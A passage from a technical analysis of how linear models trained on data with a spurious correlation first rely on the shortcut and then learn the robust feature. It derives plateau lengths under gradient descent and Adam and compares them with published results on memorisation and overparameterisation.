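In the original dataset, γ is 1 and 2p − 1 is always below 1, so no correlation causes a plateau, however strong it is. Nagarajan and colleagues let the spurious feature take the values ±B instead of ±1. Increasing B has the same effect as making the robust feature smaller, and minority errors appear once B² exceeds 1/(2p − 1).

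For p = 0.96 the threshold is γ² = 0.92, so the robust feature needs to be only about 4% weaker than the spurious one. But the effect is negligible just below the threshold. At γ² = 0.9, the minority stays misclassified for about one unit of time, and its margin never falls below −0.003. A long plateau requires γ² to be small enough that the spurious weight settles before r grows much.

In the one-hot task, 1/d corresponds to γ². A mixed weight starts at 1/(2d) and the spurious weight at (1 − 2ν)/2, or equivalently (2p − 1)/2. The minority margins therefore turn negative at once if 1/d < 2p − 1. Multiplying by d shows that this happens when the task has more than one matched coordinate, or more than two with Chiang's two-entry code. Every setting in the experiment with a correlation meets this condition easily, since even the one with the fewest matched coordinates, d = 50 and ν = 0.25, has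 25. The control has none, so the equations predict no plateau.

A robust feature can thus be weak because its value is small in every example or because it has a full-sized value in only a few. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) found that both kinds of weakness also slow learning in a two-layer network. In its analysis, each class consists of one repeated input vector. The time needed to fit a class to a given confidence is then roughly inversely proportional to the class's share of the data and to the length of its vector.

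The analogy between γ² and 1/d holds at the start of training but does not predict the length of the plateau. In the scaled four-point dataset, all examples share one robust weight, so as the majority examples become well fitted, the gradient on that weight falls to 4ν(1 − ν) of its starting value. But each increase in the robust weight also helps fit the majority examples, which lets the spurious weight shrink. For ν = 0.04 and small γ, the spurious weight falls from 3.18 to 1.93 before the two cross, after about 32/γ² units of time. With γ² = 1/d, that is 32d, about three and a half times as long as in the one-hot task. The mixed coordinates in the one-hot task avoid most of this slowdown because half of the examples that affect them are minority examples.

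The condition also depends on the optimiser. Adam rescales each weight's step, so with exact gradients and a start at zero, its first steps would move the spurious weight and all the robust weights by almost the same amount. The minority margins would then stay close to zero instead of dropping. However, Chiang trained on random batches, and Adam takes smaller steps on average for a coordinate that is missing from many batches. The spurious feature is present in every batch, so its weight can again grow faster than the robust weights. The equations therefore explain the order of events in the experiment better than their timing, and the 447 units at d = 50 are not a prediction of the 3,680 steps that the single-layer models took.

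### The recorded weight curves

Chiang recorded how the weights of two-layer linear models changed during training. Such a model multiplies the input by two weight matrices with no nonlinear function in between, so their product acts as a single weight for each input. The curves show this product averaged separately over the spurious feature, the robust feature, and the middle block of the robust feature, which holds the mixed coordinates. They cover d = 50 and d = 500, each with flip rates of 0.04 and 0.50. Some of the models had first learned to predict the spurious feature from the robust one. The curves to compare with the equations are those for the models without this pretraining.

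In those models, the spurious weights grew faster than the robust weights at first. The models reached perfect accuracy only after the weights on the middle block exceeded the spurious weights. Even then, the spurious weights were larger than the weights on the robust feature as a whole.

All three observations agree with the equations. At the crossing for ν = 0.04 and d = 50, the spurious weight and the mixed weights are both 3.39, but the matched weights are only 0.36. The robust weight averages 0.60 over all 50 coordinates, less than a fifth of the spurious weight.

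The first and third observations are stronger evidence than the second. The second follows almost from arithmetic, since no linear model can classify the whole minority correctly until the middle block outweighs the spurious feature. The first could have turned out differently. If the middle block had grown as fast as the spurious weights from the start, as the robust weight does in the original four-point dataset, there would have been no plateau. The third could also have turned out differently, because a model could have reached perfect accuracy with large weights on all coordinates.

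The curves are less useful for checking speeds. In a two-layer model, each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's weights, so the product changes slowly when both layers are small and faster as they grow. This can widen an early lead, an effect the single-layer equations do not include. The averages also hide differences between coordinates. The middle block's average can exceed the spurious weight while one of its coordinates is still below it.

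## How a stronger correlation lengthens the delay

A stronger spurious correlation can lengthen training in two ways. It gives the spurious feature a larger weight, so the robust weights must grow more before they outweigh it. It can also reduce the number of minority examples, which drive that growth. In Chiang's task, only the required growth changes, because each minority input makes up 1/(2d) of the data at every flip rate. The table of single-layer times therefore tests only the effect of the required growth.

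### The log-odds in the single-layer results

Before the robust weights matter, the spurious weight settles at its log-odds, ln((1 − ν)/ν). If the mixed weights grew at a constant speed until they reached that value, the delay would be proportional to the log-odds. To isolate the delay, subtract from each average time the time of the control (ν = 0.50) at the same d. For d = 50 and ν = 0.04 this leaves 3,680 − 306 = 3,374 steps, and dividing by ln 24 = 3.178 gives 1,062 steps per unit of log-odds. The other settings give:

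| | ν = 0.04 | ν = 0.10 | ν = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 3.178 | 2.197 | 1.099 |
| Steps per unit, d = 50 | 1,062 | 1,073 | 1,014 |
| Steps per unit, d = 100 | 1,616 | 1,574 | 1,476 |
| Steps per unit, d = 500 | 3,320 | 3,339 | 3,409 |

Along each row, the delay changes by a factor of about three, but the quotient varies by only 6%, 9% and 3%. Dividing by other simple measures of the correlation gives quotients that vary much more. At d = 50, dividing by 1 − 2ν, which is also zero in the control, gives 3,667, 2,948 and 2,228. Dividing by 1/ν, as if the delay depended on how rare the minority is, gives 135, 236 and 279.

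The proportionality is only approximate. At d = 100 the fall from 1,616 to 1,476 is more than seven standard errors, so chance doesn't explain it. The subtraction also assumes that the control's time adds to the delay, which nobody has checked. Without the subtraction, the quotients at d = 50 are 1,158, 1,212 and 1,293, so the fit is looser but still recognisable. Three flip rates are also few for establishing the shape of a curve.

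Gradient flow predicts that the delay rises somewhat more steeply than the log-odds. As ν falls from 0.25 to 0.04, the log-odds grows by a factor of 2.9 and the gradient-flow time by 3.9, while the measured delays grow by 3.0, 3.2 and 2.8 at the three values of d. One likely reason the measured delays grow less than gradient flow predicts is that Adam's rescaling cancels part of the mixed weights' slowdown near the end of the plateau, and this slowdown is larger when ν is small. This is a guess, since the equations for Adam on this task remain unsolved.

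If the fit holds beyond the tested range, even a very strong correlation adds little further delay. At d = 500, cutting the flip rate from 0.04 to 0.01 would raise the time to perfect accuracy from 11,127 steps to about 16,000.

### Concentrated and evenly spread minority examples

That mild growth depends on where the minority examples lie. Suppose the spurious feature fails with probability ν on every coordinate, instead of half the time on a few mixed coordinates. Its overall accuracy is still 1 − ν, and its weight settles at the same log-odds. But each minority input now has probability ν/d instead of 1/(2d), which makes it 12.5 times rarer at ν = 0.04.

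All robust weights now have the same size, b, and follow the equations of the scaled four-point dataset, with b in place of r and γ² = 1/d. When d is large, the spurious weight a stays close to its balance point, where (1 − ν)σ(−(b + a)) = νσ(a − b). The robust weights then grow at the rate

b′ = (2ν/d)σ(a − b).

At the start of the plateau, this speed is 2ν(1 − ν)/d. When ν = 0.04, that is 15% of a mixed coordinate's speed in Chiang's version.

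The distance, on the other hand, is shorter, because the spurious weight declines as b grows. Setting a = b in the balance condition shows that they meet at ½ ln((2 − 3ν)/ν). Adding up the time from b = 0 to this point gives an exact result for large d:

T = (d/4ν) · [ln((2 − 3ν)/ν) + ((1 − 2ν)/(1 − ν)) · (2 − ln((2 − 3ν)/(1 − ν)))].

The table compares this with a numerical solution for the concentrated design.

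| Flip rate ν | T, concentrated | Spurious weight when overtaken | T, evenly spread | Spurious weight when overtaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 9.3d | 3.51 | 32.0d | 1.93 |
| 0.10 | 6.1d | 2.23 | 10.1d | 1.42 |
| 0.25 | 2.4d | 0.96 | 2.6d | 0.80 |

The arrangement hardly matters at ν = 0.25 but makes a large difference at ν = 0.04, even though a model that used only the shortcut would have the same accuracy and loss in both designs.

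For small ν the exact formula simplifies to T ≈ (d/4ν)(ln(1/ν) + 2). The logarithm comes from the distance the weights must travel, and the factor 1/ν comes from their speed. Majority and minority examples both contribute to the speed at order ν, because the model already fits the majority examples, so they pull weakly, while the minority examples pull strongly but make up only a share ν of each coordinate's data. In the concentrated design the same approximation gives T ≈ 2d(ln(1/ν) + 2), with no factor 1/ν, because half of the data on a mixed coordinate is minority data at any flip rate. The ratio of the first time to the second tends to 1/(8ν), because the evenly spread weights start about 4ν times as fast but have half as far to go.

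A rare group does not always lengthen training by a factor of 1/ν, even when all examples share the same weight. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) solves an example with a single weight x, a majority loss x²/2 and a minority loss δ(x − c)²/2, where δ is small. Starting from x = −2c, gradient flow takes about ln(2/δ) units of time to reach x = 0, the best value for the majority alone. This takes 5.25 units for δ = 0.01 and 9.90 for δ = 0.0001. After that, the time needed to close a given fraction of the remaining gap barely depends on δ.

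But in this example the weight never has to fit the minority. It converges to δc/(1 + δ), a compromise very close to the weight that minimizes the majority's loss, and the curvature of that loss brings it there quickly. On a dataset with a shortcut, however, the minority margins must become positive, and the majority contributes little of the gradient that raises them.

The correlation also determines whether minority errors appear at all, but through a different quantity, 1 − 2ν. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analysed very wide neural networks, whose training is close to that of a linear model. If the spurious feature has strength β_s and the core feature strength β_c, the minority's expected margin turns negative early in training when β_s(1 − 2ν) > β_c. With β_s = 1 and β_c = γ², this is the threshold found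 for the scaled four-point dataset. As ν falls from 0.10 to 0.04, 1 − 2ν rises only from 0.80 to 0.92 while the evenly spread delay triples, so the condition for a plateau to begin is a poor predictor of its length.

*A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) describes a similar early loss of accuracy on rare classes and calls it the "minority initial drop". As with a spurious feature, the drop happens because the majority dominates the first gradient steps.

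All of these times assume plain gradient descent, and a different optimiser could change the comparison between the two designs. In *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026) derived upper and lower bounds on how long training stays in a region where each step favours the majority over the minority, which can be any small group. As the minority's influence shrinks, these bounds grow more slowly for sign descent, which is similar to Adam, than for gradient descent.

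The bounds concern leaving that region rather than reaching perfect accuracy, so they do not replace the figures above. They suggest that Adam would weaken the factor 1/ν in the evenly spread design. Chiang's table does not show whether this happens, because all its runs used the concentrated design.

### Squared loss and separate timescales

The logarithm in these results comes from the logistic loss, which lets the spurious weight grow until it reaches the log-odds. Squared loss, ½(1 − m)², penalises any margin m that differs from 1, including margins that are too large. An example's pull is then 1 − m, and the equations become linear. With ρ = 1 − 2ν, the evenly spread design gives

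a′ = ρ(1 − b) − a and b′ = (1/d)(1 − b − ρa).

The spurious weight quickly settles at a = ρ(1 − b). Substituting this into the second equation gives b′ = (1/d)(1 − ρ²)(1 − b), and the weights meet at b = ρ/(1 + ρ). The time to perfect accuracy is therefore

T = d · ln(2 − 2ν)/(4ν(1 − ν)),

or 4.2d, 1.6d and 0.5d for the three flip rates. The logarithm of 1/ν is gone, but the factor 1/ν remains. It comes from 1 − ρ² = 4ν(1 − ν), which is the share of the label's variation that the shortcut fails to explain. The robust weight can only learn from that share.

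In *Bias in Motion* (2024), Jain, Nobahari and colleagues solved a richer linear model with the same loss. Their inputs come from two Gaussian clouds centred on opposite sides of the origin. The vector from the origin to one of the centres is called the shift. Every input is labelled +1 if it lies on one side of the plane perpendicular to a fixed "teacher" vector, and −1 if it lies on the other.

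To create a spurious correlation, Jain and colleagues gave the shift a small overlap with the teacher. Most points in one cloud then have the label +1, and most in the other have −1. A linear "student" can classify most points correctly based only on their cloud, but it must align with the teacher to get the rest right.

The student sees one fresh example per step. Jain and colleagues tracked a few summary numbers: its overlap with the shift, its overlap with the teacher and its squared length. They proved that, as the number of dimensions grows, these follow differential equations with explicit solutions, and simulations in 1,000 dimensions agreed closely. Let v be the squared length of the shift divided by the number of dimensions, Δ the variance of the noise in each cloud, and η/2 the learning rate. The student aligns with the shift on the timescale

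τ_M = 1/(η(v + Δ)),

and turns towards the teacher on the timescale

τ_R = 1/(ηΔ).

In the paper's illustration, v = 16, Δ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, and the shortcut classifies 90% of the examples correctly. The timescale is then 0.12 for learning the shortcut and 20 for replacing it, where one unit of time is as many examples as there are dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, the student would learn the shortcut within a few hundred examples and need tens of thousands to replace it.

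The shortcut's accuracy of 90% appears in neither timescale, but the formulas agree with the factor 1/ν above if the inputs' total variation along the teacher direction stays fixed. In both models, the spurious weight settles first, and the robust weight then learns from the variation in the robust feature that the shortcut does not account for. This remaining variation is 4ν(1 − ν) on the evenly spread data and Δ in the two-cloud model. Shrinking the noise in the two-cloud model makes the shortcut more accurate, which lowers Δ and slows the student's turn towards the teacher. The shortcut also becomes more accurate if the shift overlaps more with the teacher, but this increases the total variation along the teacher direction and leaves τ_R unchanged. If that total stays fixed, raising the shortcut's accuracy from 90% to 96% lengthens τ_R by a factor of about 1.5. The same change multiplies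 the delay by 2.6 on the evenly spread data with squared loss.

Jain and colleagues also found that when the two clouds differ in size, variance and teacher, the student's preference between them can go through up to three phases. The student first does better on the cloud that is larger and less noisy, because its labels are more uniform. It then favours the cloud with the higher variance, and finally the one with the greater product of size and standard deviation. The group with the higher error partway through training may therefore not be the one with the higher error at the end.

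In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026), the delay also depends on an unexplained remainder. Grokking is a long gap between fitting the training data and doing well on new data. In the paper's setup, a core feature εy determines the label but has a small magnitude ε, and many nuisance features are noise unrelated to the label. On a finite training set, the noise still matches some of the labels by chance, so the model first uses it to fit them. If q is the share of the labels' variation that the noise cannot fit, the model learns the core feature on a timescale of about 1/(εq).

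With 400 examples and 360 noise features, q is about 0.1, and it falls towards zero as the number of noise features approaches the number of examples. The model's mistaken preference here comes from chance matches rather than a real correlation, but a small remainder delays learning in the same way.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) derives exactly how much a linear regression relies on a spurious feature once training is complete. This depends partly on how much of the spurious feature's variation the core feature leaves unexplained.

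### When the shortcut is never wrong

In the evenly spread design, the time to perfect accuracy grows without limit as ν shrinks toward zero, but drops to zero at ν = 0 exactly. The spurious feature is then right on every training example, so the first step gives them all a positive margin. The inputs that the model would get wrong no longer occur, so they don't affect its accuracy.

The equations show how the model treats those inputs if they turn up later. With no minority examples the weights follow

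a′ = σ(−(b + a)) and b′ = (1/d)σ(−(b + a)),

so b = a/d throughout training. An example on which the spurious feature points the wrong way has margin b − a = −(1 − 1/d)a. This is negative from the first step and keeps falling, because a never stops growing. More training only makes the model more confident in its mistakes. It also brings the model no closer to a better solution, since weights in the proportion 1 to 1/d are already the max-margin classifier for these data.

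Tachet des Combes and colleagues produced such a failure with photographs of cats and dogs. They brightened the dog pictures and darkened the cat pictures, which made brightness a perfect predictor of the label, and trained a standard deep network on the altered pictures. The network classified every test picture correctly when the test set was altered the same way, but its accuracy on the unaltered test pictures was 43.2%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

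In Chiang's task the flip rate cannot approach zero gradually. The shortcut can fail only if at least one coordinate is mixed, so the smallest positive flip rate is 1/(2d), or 1% at d = 50. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* studies the approach to zero in another model, where the minority's share shrinks faster than 1/ln d as the number of dimensions d grows. After the training that its theorem covers, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority.

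A model can end up in the same position at a positive flip rate if it memorises the minority examples. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained a linear model on a core feature, a spurious feature that was right on 90% of the training examples, and a block of random noise. They made the spurious feature five times as large as the core one. Without the noise, the model learned the spurious feature first and then moved to the core feature, which ended the delay. With the noise, the model fitted each minority example using that example's own random pattern. Training accuracy became perfect, the minority examples stopped increasing the core weight, and the model failed on new minority examples.

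Bayat and colleagues also proved that, with enough noise features and a large enough spurious feature, the model's predictions on new data follow the shortcut almost everywhere. The theorem holds even when the shortcut is right on only 50.1% of the training examples. So when a model can memorise, a weak correlation can cause a lasting failure. In Chiang's task it causes only a short delay, because the models had nothing to memorise and could fit the minority examples only by learning the robust weights.

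Rescaling the inputs can change the outcome on data of this kind. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) calculated the max-margin classifier after whitening, which removes correlations between the inputs and gives them all the same variance. Their formulas assume more noise features than training examples. If the core and spurious features each have a small random error, with variance 0.01 before scaling, then at ν = 0.10 the core feature contributes 0.97 to a typical score and the spurious feature contributes 0.02. At ν = 0.01 the contributions are 0.83 and 0.16. As ν approaches zero, both tend to 0.50, because nothing in the training data distinguishes one feature from the other.

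## How more input dimensions lengthen the delay

The log-odds determine how far the mixed weights must climb, and the weights climb more slowly as the number of coordinates, d, increases. Chiang's intuition for the longer training times at large d was that each coordinate appears in only one of every d examples. Under plain gradient descent, the delay is exactly proportional to d. The times in Chiang's table grow much more slowly, roughly as the square root of d, probably because of the optimiser.

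### One example in d

Each example contributes to the gradient for the spurious weight and for exactly one robust weight. The total gradient across the robust weights is therefore the same at d = 500 as at d = 50. When all weights are zero, each robust weight grows at rate 1/(2d), and these rates add up to 1/2 for any d.

But each coordinate has its own weight, so the model cannot combine these pushes, and the climb takes at least 2d times the log-odds. For ν = 0.04, the time in the numerical solution rises from 447 units at d = 50 to about 4,600 at d = 500.

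With plain gradient descent, drawing random batches of any size does not change this average speed. When batches are small, a coordinate is missing from most steps, but it makes up a larger share of the batch when it appears, and the two effects cancel.

### The margin and the perceptron bound

The same growth can also be seen geometrically. A vector that separates the data in the one-hot task needs a sizeable weight on many coordinates, so as d grows, the vector gets longer and the best margin relative to its length shrinks.

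The shortest separating vector is easy to find. Suppose every margin must be at least 1 and the spurious weight is a, between 0 and 1. Each matched weight must then be at least 1 − a and each mixed weight at least 1 + a, which makes the squared length

a² + (1 − 2ν)d(1 − a)² + 2νd(1 + a)².

For ν up to 1/4, the smallest value of this expression is

S = d − (1 − 4ν)²d²/(d + 1).

For larger ν, the best choice is a = 0, and S = d. At ν = 0.04, S is 15.4 for d = 50 and 147.9 for d = 500. Each input has length √2, so the largest margin, with inputs and weights scaled to length 1, is 1/√(2S). This margin falls from 0.18 at d = 50 to 0.058 at d = 500, a factor of about 3.1. A margin proportional to 1/√d would fall by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

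This margin also limits how many corrections the perceptron makes. The perceptron, an older training rule than logistic regression with gradient descent, looks at one example at a time and adds yx to the weights w only if its prediction is wrong. Let u be the shortest separating vector, which has length √S, and let M be the number of corrections. Each correction raises w·u by at least 1, so w·u is at least M. Each correction also raises the squared length of w by at most 2, because the example had a margin of zero or less and its input has squared length 2. The length of w is therefore at most √(2M). Since w·u cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, M ≤ √(2M) · √S, and so M ≤ 2S.

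To reach perfect accuracy, the perceptron also needs at least one correction for each of the 2νd mixed coordinates. Without a correction, a mixed coordinate's weight stays at zero, so the spurious weight alone determines the predictions for both of that coordinate's inputs, and one of them is wrong.

| Flip rate ν | Corrections, d = 50 | Corrections, d = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4 to 30 | 40 to 295 |
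| 0.10 | 10 to 64 | 100 to 640 |
| 0.25 | 25 to 100 | 250 to 1,000 |

Both limits grow in proportion to d, or very nearly so. But they fall as the correlation gets stronger, while the training times in Chiang's table rise. A strong shortcut makes the task geometrically easier, because the spurious weight can handle most coordinates and only a few need a large weight of their own. The perceptron benefits because it corrects even a rare error with a full-sized update, whereas gradient descent scales the update by the error's share of the data, which is 1/(2d) for each minority input.

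The bound is also on the number of corrections, not the number of examples. When the perceptron still misclassifies only one minority input, it makes no further corrections until that input appears, which takes 100 examples on average at d = 50 and 1,000 at d = 500.

For gradient descent itself, a guarantee based on the margin greatly overestimates the time to perfect accuracy. At ν = 0.04, Ji and Telgarsky's bound on the loss guarantees perfect accuracy on this task after about 365,000 steps at d = 50 and about 70 million at d = 500. The actual times, in the same units, are about 900 and 9,200 steps. The guaranteed time grows 190-fold because it depends on d through both the margin and the rarity of the last misclassified input.

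### Square-root growth in the measured times

The measured steps per unit of log-odds were nearly constant across flip rates, so we can average them at each d and compare the averages with these predictions.

| d | Measured steps per unit | Growth proportional to d | 150√d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,050 | 1,050 | 1,061 |
| 100 | 1,555 | 2,100 | 1,500 |
| 500 | 3,356 | 10,500 | 3,354 |

A tenfold increase in d lengthens the delay by a factor of 3.2, where plain gradient descent would need ten times as long. With the control's time at the same d added back, the whole table follows a simple formula:

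T ≈ T(control) + 150√d · ln((1 − ν)/ν).

With one fitted constant, the formula matches the delay to within 7% in all nine settings that have a correlation. But these settings cover only three values of d, and the delay is only approximately proportional to the square root of d. From d = 50 to d = 100 it grows by a factor of 1.48 instead of √2 ≈ 1.41, a gap of about three standard errors.

In this formula, the dimension and the correlation each amplify the other's effect. Going from d = 50 to d = 500 adds 270 steps in the control, which has no shortcut (from 306 to 576, a 1.9-fold increase). With a strong shortcut, at ν = 0.04, it adds 7,447 steps (from 3,680 to 11,127, a 3.0-fold increase). In the control, a robust weight only needs the right sign, so slower growth adds few steps. With a shortcut, the weight has to grow much more, and it grows more slowly the whole way.

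The control's own growth is harder to interpret, because it depends on the unreported starting weights.

### How Adam treats rare coordinates

Adam rescales gradients, so the average step on a weight is roughly the learning rate times the ratio of the gradient's mean to its root mean square. For a rare coordinate, the mean and the root mean square shrink at different rates.

Take batches of B examples and suppose that every example on a coordinate pushes its weight with the same strength g. An average batch contains B/d such examples, so the mean gradient is g/d. The mean of the squared gradient has two parts. One is the square of the mean, g²/d². The other comes from the chance variation in how often the coordinate appears, and is about g²/(Bd). The ratio is then

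(g/d) / √(g²/d² + g²/(Bd)) = 1/√(1 + d/B).

Under Adam, the strength g cancels in the ratio of the mean gradient to its root mean square. If the batch size B is much larger than d, every batch contains many examples of each coordinate, so the ratio is close to 1 and the dimension has little effect on the delay. If B is much smaller than d, the root mean square is about g/√(Bd) and the ratio is about √(B/d), so the steps shrink as 1/√d and the delay grows as √d. With a single example per batch, the gradient is g in one step out of d and zero in the rest. Its mean is g/d but its root mean square is g/√d, so the average step is 1/√d of the learning rate.

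On the plateau, a mixed coordinate's examples push on it with unequal strength. At ν = 0.04, half of them push with strength near 0.04 and half with strength near 0.96. Because this adds variation, the term d/B has to be multiplied by a number between 1 and 2 that depends on the flip rate and the stage of training.

The formula can be checked against the absolute step counts as well as their growth. At a learning rate of 0.001, a model with one output needs at least 1,000 steps to move a weight by one unit. The formula then matches the measured 1,050 steps at d = 50 only if the batches are so large that it predicts about 1,420 steps at d = 500, less than half the measured number. A model with two outputs moves its score twice as fast, so it needs at least 500 steps per unit. The expression 500√(1 + d/12) gives 1,137, 1,528 and 3,266 steps at d = 50, 100 and 500, within about 8% of the measured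 values. With the correction for unequal pushes, the 12 corresponds to actual batches of roughly 15 to 25 examples.

This suggests that Chiang's models had two outputs and small batches, though the paper reports neither. The inference is rough because it assumes that the mixed weights move by exactly the log-odds. Under Adam, the mixed weights may overtake the spurious weight before it settles at the log-odds.

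The formula also leaves out a smaller effect of dimension. Accuracy is perfect only when the slowest mixed coordinate has crossed, and at ν = 0.04 there are four mixed coordinates at d = 50 but 40 at d = 500. How often each one appears varies by chance, so the slowest of 40 is likely to lag further behind the average than the slowest of four. This probably adds a few per cent to the delay at large d.

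If the explanation is right, the growth with d should mostly disappear when each batch holds many times more examples than there are coordinates. Rerunning the experiment with several batch sizes could test this prediction, which Chiang's table cannot do.

### Word frequencies and the most common feature

Kunstner and Bach found a similar contrast between linear and square-root growth in next-word prediction. Their analysis helps show why sparsity slows plain gradient descent, although the square-root growth they found has a different origin from Adam's.

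With one-hot words and squared loss, the curvature of the loss along a word's weights equals the word's frequency. The most common word therefore has the highest curvature, which limits the step size because larger steps would overshoot on that word's weights. At that step size, the weights for rare words converge slowly. When the frequency of the k-th most common word is proportional to 1/k^α, the number of steps grows as d^α for α below 1. For α above 1, it does not grow with d, because a few common words account for most of the error.

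If all d words were equally common, there would be no slowdown. Every curvature would be 1/d, so gradient descent could use a step size of d and solve the problem in a single step. Under squared loss, a larger step size can thus make up for rarity alone, but learning is slow when rare features share a step size with a common one.

In Chiang's task, the robust coordinates are equally rare, but the spurious feature is present in every example. Under squared loss, the spurious feature's curvature is 1, which limits a stable fixed step size to about 2 at any d. Without this feature, the step size could grow with d and cancel the effect of sparsity. The spurious feature therefore raises the target for the mixed weights and also rules out the simplest way to speed them up. The limit is less strict under logistic loss, which allows larger steps.

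Kunstner and Bach's square root for sign descent comes from overshooting. With step size η, a weight that gets close to its target jumps back and forth across it, with an error of about η/2. Over d possible next words the squared errors add up to about dη²/4, so η has to shrink as 1/√d, and the weights that start furthest from their targets need a number of steps proportional to √d. This holds for any α above 1/2. When α is above 1, gradient descent needs no extra steps as d grows, so sign descent scales worse. Both predictions at α = 1 matched their measurements on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with vocabularies of up to 32,000 tokens.

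Their calculations use the exact gradient over the whole dataset at each step. If sign descent used exact gradients in Chiang's task and started from zero, the spurious weight and the mixed weights would grow at the same speed, and the delay would not grow with d. The square root in Chiang's table must therefore come from the random batches. Both square roots appear with Adam-like steps, but the matching exponents are a coincidence, and the text experiments do not confirm the explanation of Chiang's table.

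### Noise inputs with fresh data

The coordinates Chiang adds all belong to the robust feature. If the added inputs were instead pure noise, unrelated to the label or to any other input, their effect would depend on whether each training step uses new data.

Suppose a noise input z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and has weight v. Its average push is the average of σ(−m) · yz over all examples. Integration by parts turns this into

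−v · (average of σ(m)σ(−m)).

The average update to v is zero when v is zero, and otherwise it moves v towards zero. If training starts at zero and follows the average gradient, the noise weights never move, so the length of the plateau doesn't depend on the number of noise inputs.

With random batches, the noise weights fluctuate around zero because the noise in a small batch agrees with the labels slightly more or less than half the time. With many noise inputs, these small fluctuations add up to a random error in the score, which can make the model misclassify an example with a small margin. Adam makes this worse because its steps on a noise weight do not shrink with the gradients. It is unknown how much longer the delay in Chiang's task would be with noise inputs.

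### A fixed training set

On a fixed training set, each example has the same noise every time it is used, so the noise no longer averages out. The model can then memorise individual examples, as in the linear experiment by Bayat and colleagues.

A fixed training set would already change Chiang's original task, because it could leave out some minority inputs. Each minority input makes up 1/(2d) of the data, so a set of 1,000 examples at d = 500 would miss about 37% of them. Nothing in that set would train the model to classify the missing inputs correctly. At ν = 0.04, the set would need about 430 examples at d = 50 and about 6,700 at d = 500 to have a 95% chance of including every minority input.

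With noise inputs, the model may fail on new copies of a minority input even if that input appears many times in the training set. Suppose the spurious feature in the four-point dataset is ±k instead of ±1, and each example also has a noise vector of squared length L². If there are enough noise inputs that any two of these vectors are almost orthogonal, the model can raise one example's margin through its noise with almost no effect on the others.

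The max-margin classifier has to decide how to divide the work. Let c be the core feature's contribution to the margin and s the spurious feature's. Suppose the majority is so large that memorising it would require very long weights. The two features must then fit the majority by themselves, so c + s = 1. On a minority example they contribute only c − s, and its noise has to supply the missing 2s. The squared length of the weights is

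(1 − s)² + s²/k² + 4n_min s²/L²,

where n_min is the number of minority examples. The smallest value is at s = 1/(1 + 1/k² + 4n_min/L²). On a new minority example the memorised noise is of no use, and the margin is c − s = 1 − 2s. It is negative when

n_min < (L²/4)(1 − 1/k²).

The model therefore fails on new minority examples when the number of minority examples in training, rather than their share, is too small. For k = 5 the limit is 0.24L². For k = 1 the right-hand side is zero, so the max-margin classifier still labels new minority examples correctly, though possibly by a small margin. In this setting, memorisation does lasting harm only if the spurious feature is also larger than the core feature.

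The model uses the spurious feature here because splitting the weight between features shortens the weight vector. A post from the Stanford AI Lab gives a small regression example of the same effect. A single training example has one active core input of size 1, a spurious input of size 1 and a target of 2. Using the core input alone requires a weight of 2, so the weight vector has squared length 4. Putting a weight of 1 on each input fits the target equally well and reduces the squared length to 2.

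Bayat and colleagues used k = 5 in their linear experiment. They also tried two spurious features at once, each of which was five times as large as the core feature and matched the label on 90% of the training examples. With noise inputs, a model given ordinary training did no better than guessing on new examples from the rarest group, but it generalised well to all groups when the noise inputs were removed.

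Evidence from real images is less direct. Bayat and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Ordinary training reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 72.6% on the worst group. They measured memorisation by estimating how much the model's confidence in an example's label depended on training on that example. The dependence was stronger for birds on the unusual background. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but rare examples could also score higher because few others resemble them.

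### Larger models and the minority

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, directly varied how much the model could memorise. They measured worst-group error, the highest error rate among the groups formed by each combination of label and spurious feature. They weighted the training loss so that every group counted equally, regardless of size.

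Sagawa and colleagues simulated a dataset with 3,000 training examples, 90% of them in the majority. Each example had 100 core inputs and 100 spurious inputs, and the core inputs were much noisier. The team passed these inputs through a layer of fixed random weights and trained a logistic regression on the outputs. They varied the model's size by changing the number of outputs. The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit all the training data. In much larger models, which fitted every training example, worst-group error levelled off at around 55%, worse than guessing. Average error fell as the models grew, so someone who looked only at the average would have chosen the larger model.

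Larger models no longer had a higher worst-group error when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious inputs with noise centred on zero, or when the majority and minority groups were equally large. These two controls link the higher error to the spurious feature.

The same pattern appears in photographs. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits in which blonde hair is correlated with gender, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, and the largest ones exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had an error of 26.6%, while models large enough to fit all the training images had at least 42.4%.

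To explain these results, Sagawa and colleagues analysed a linear model with one core input, one spurious input and N noise inputs. Their theorem assumes at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example and a spurious input with little noise. For large enough N, the max-margin classifier then has a worst-group error of at least 2/3. In a comparable case with unlimited data, no noise inputs and equally weighted groups, the error is below 1/4.

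The proof also compares the lengths of weight vectors, but unlike in the calculation with k, the core input is noisy and does not determine the label. A model that relies on the core input has to memorise a fixed share of all n examples, so the squared length of its weight vector grows with n. If the model relies on the spurious input instead, it has to memorise only the minority, and the squared length grows with n_min. When the minority is small enough, relying on the spurious input therefore gives the shorter vector, even if the two features have the same size.

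This noise also limits the comparison with Chiang's task. With unweighted training, the worst-group error in the simulation was above 48% at every model size, including those too small to memorise. In Chiang's task the robust feature has no noise, and unweighted training reaches perfect accuracy.

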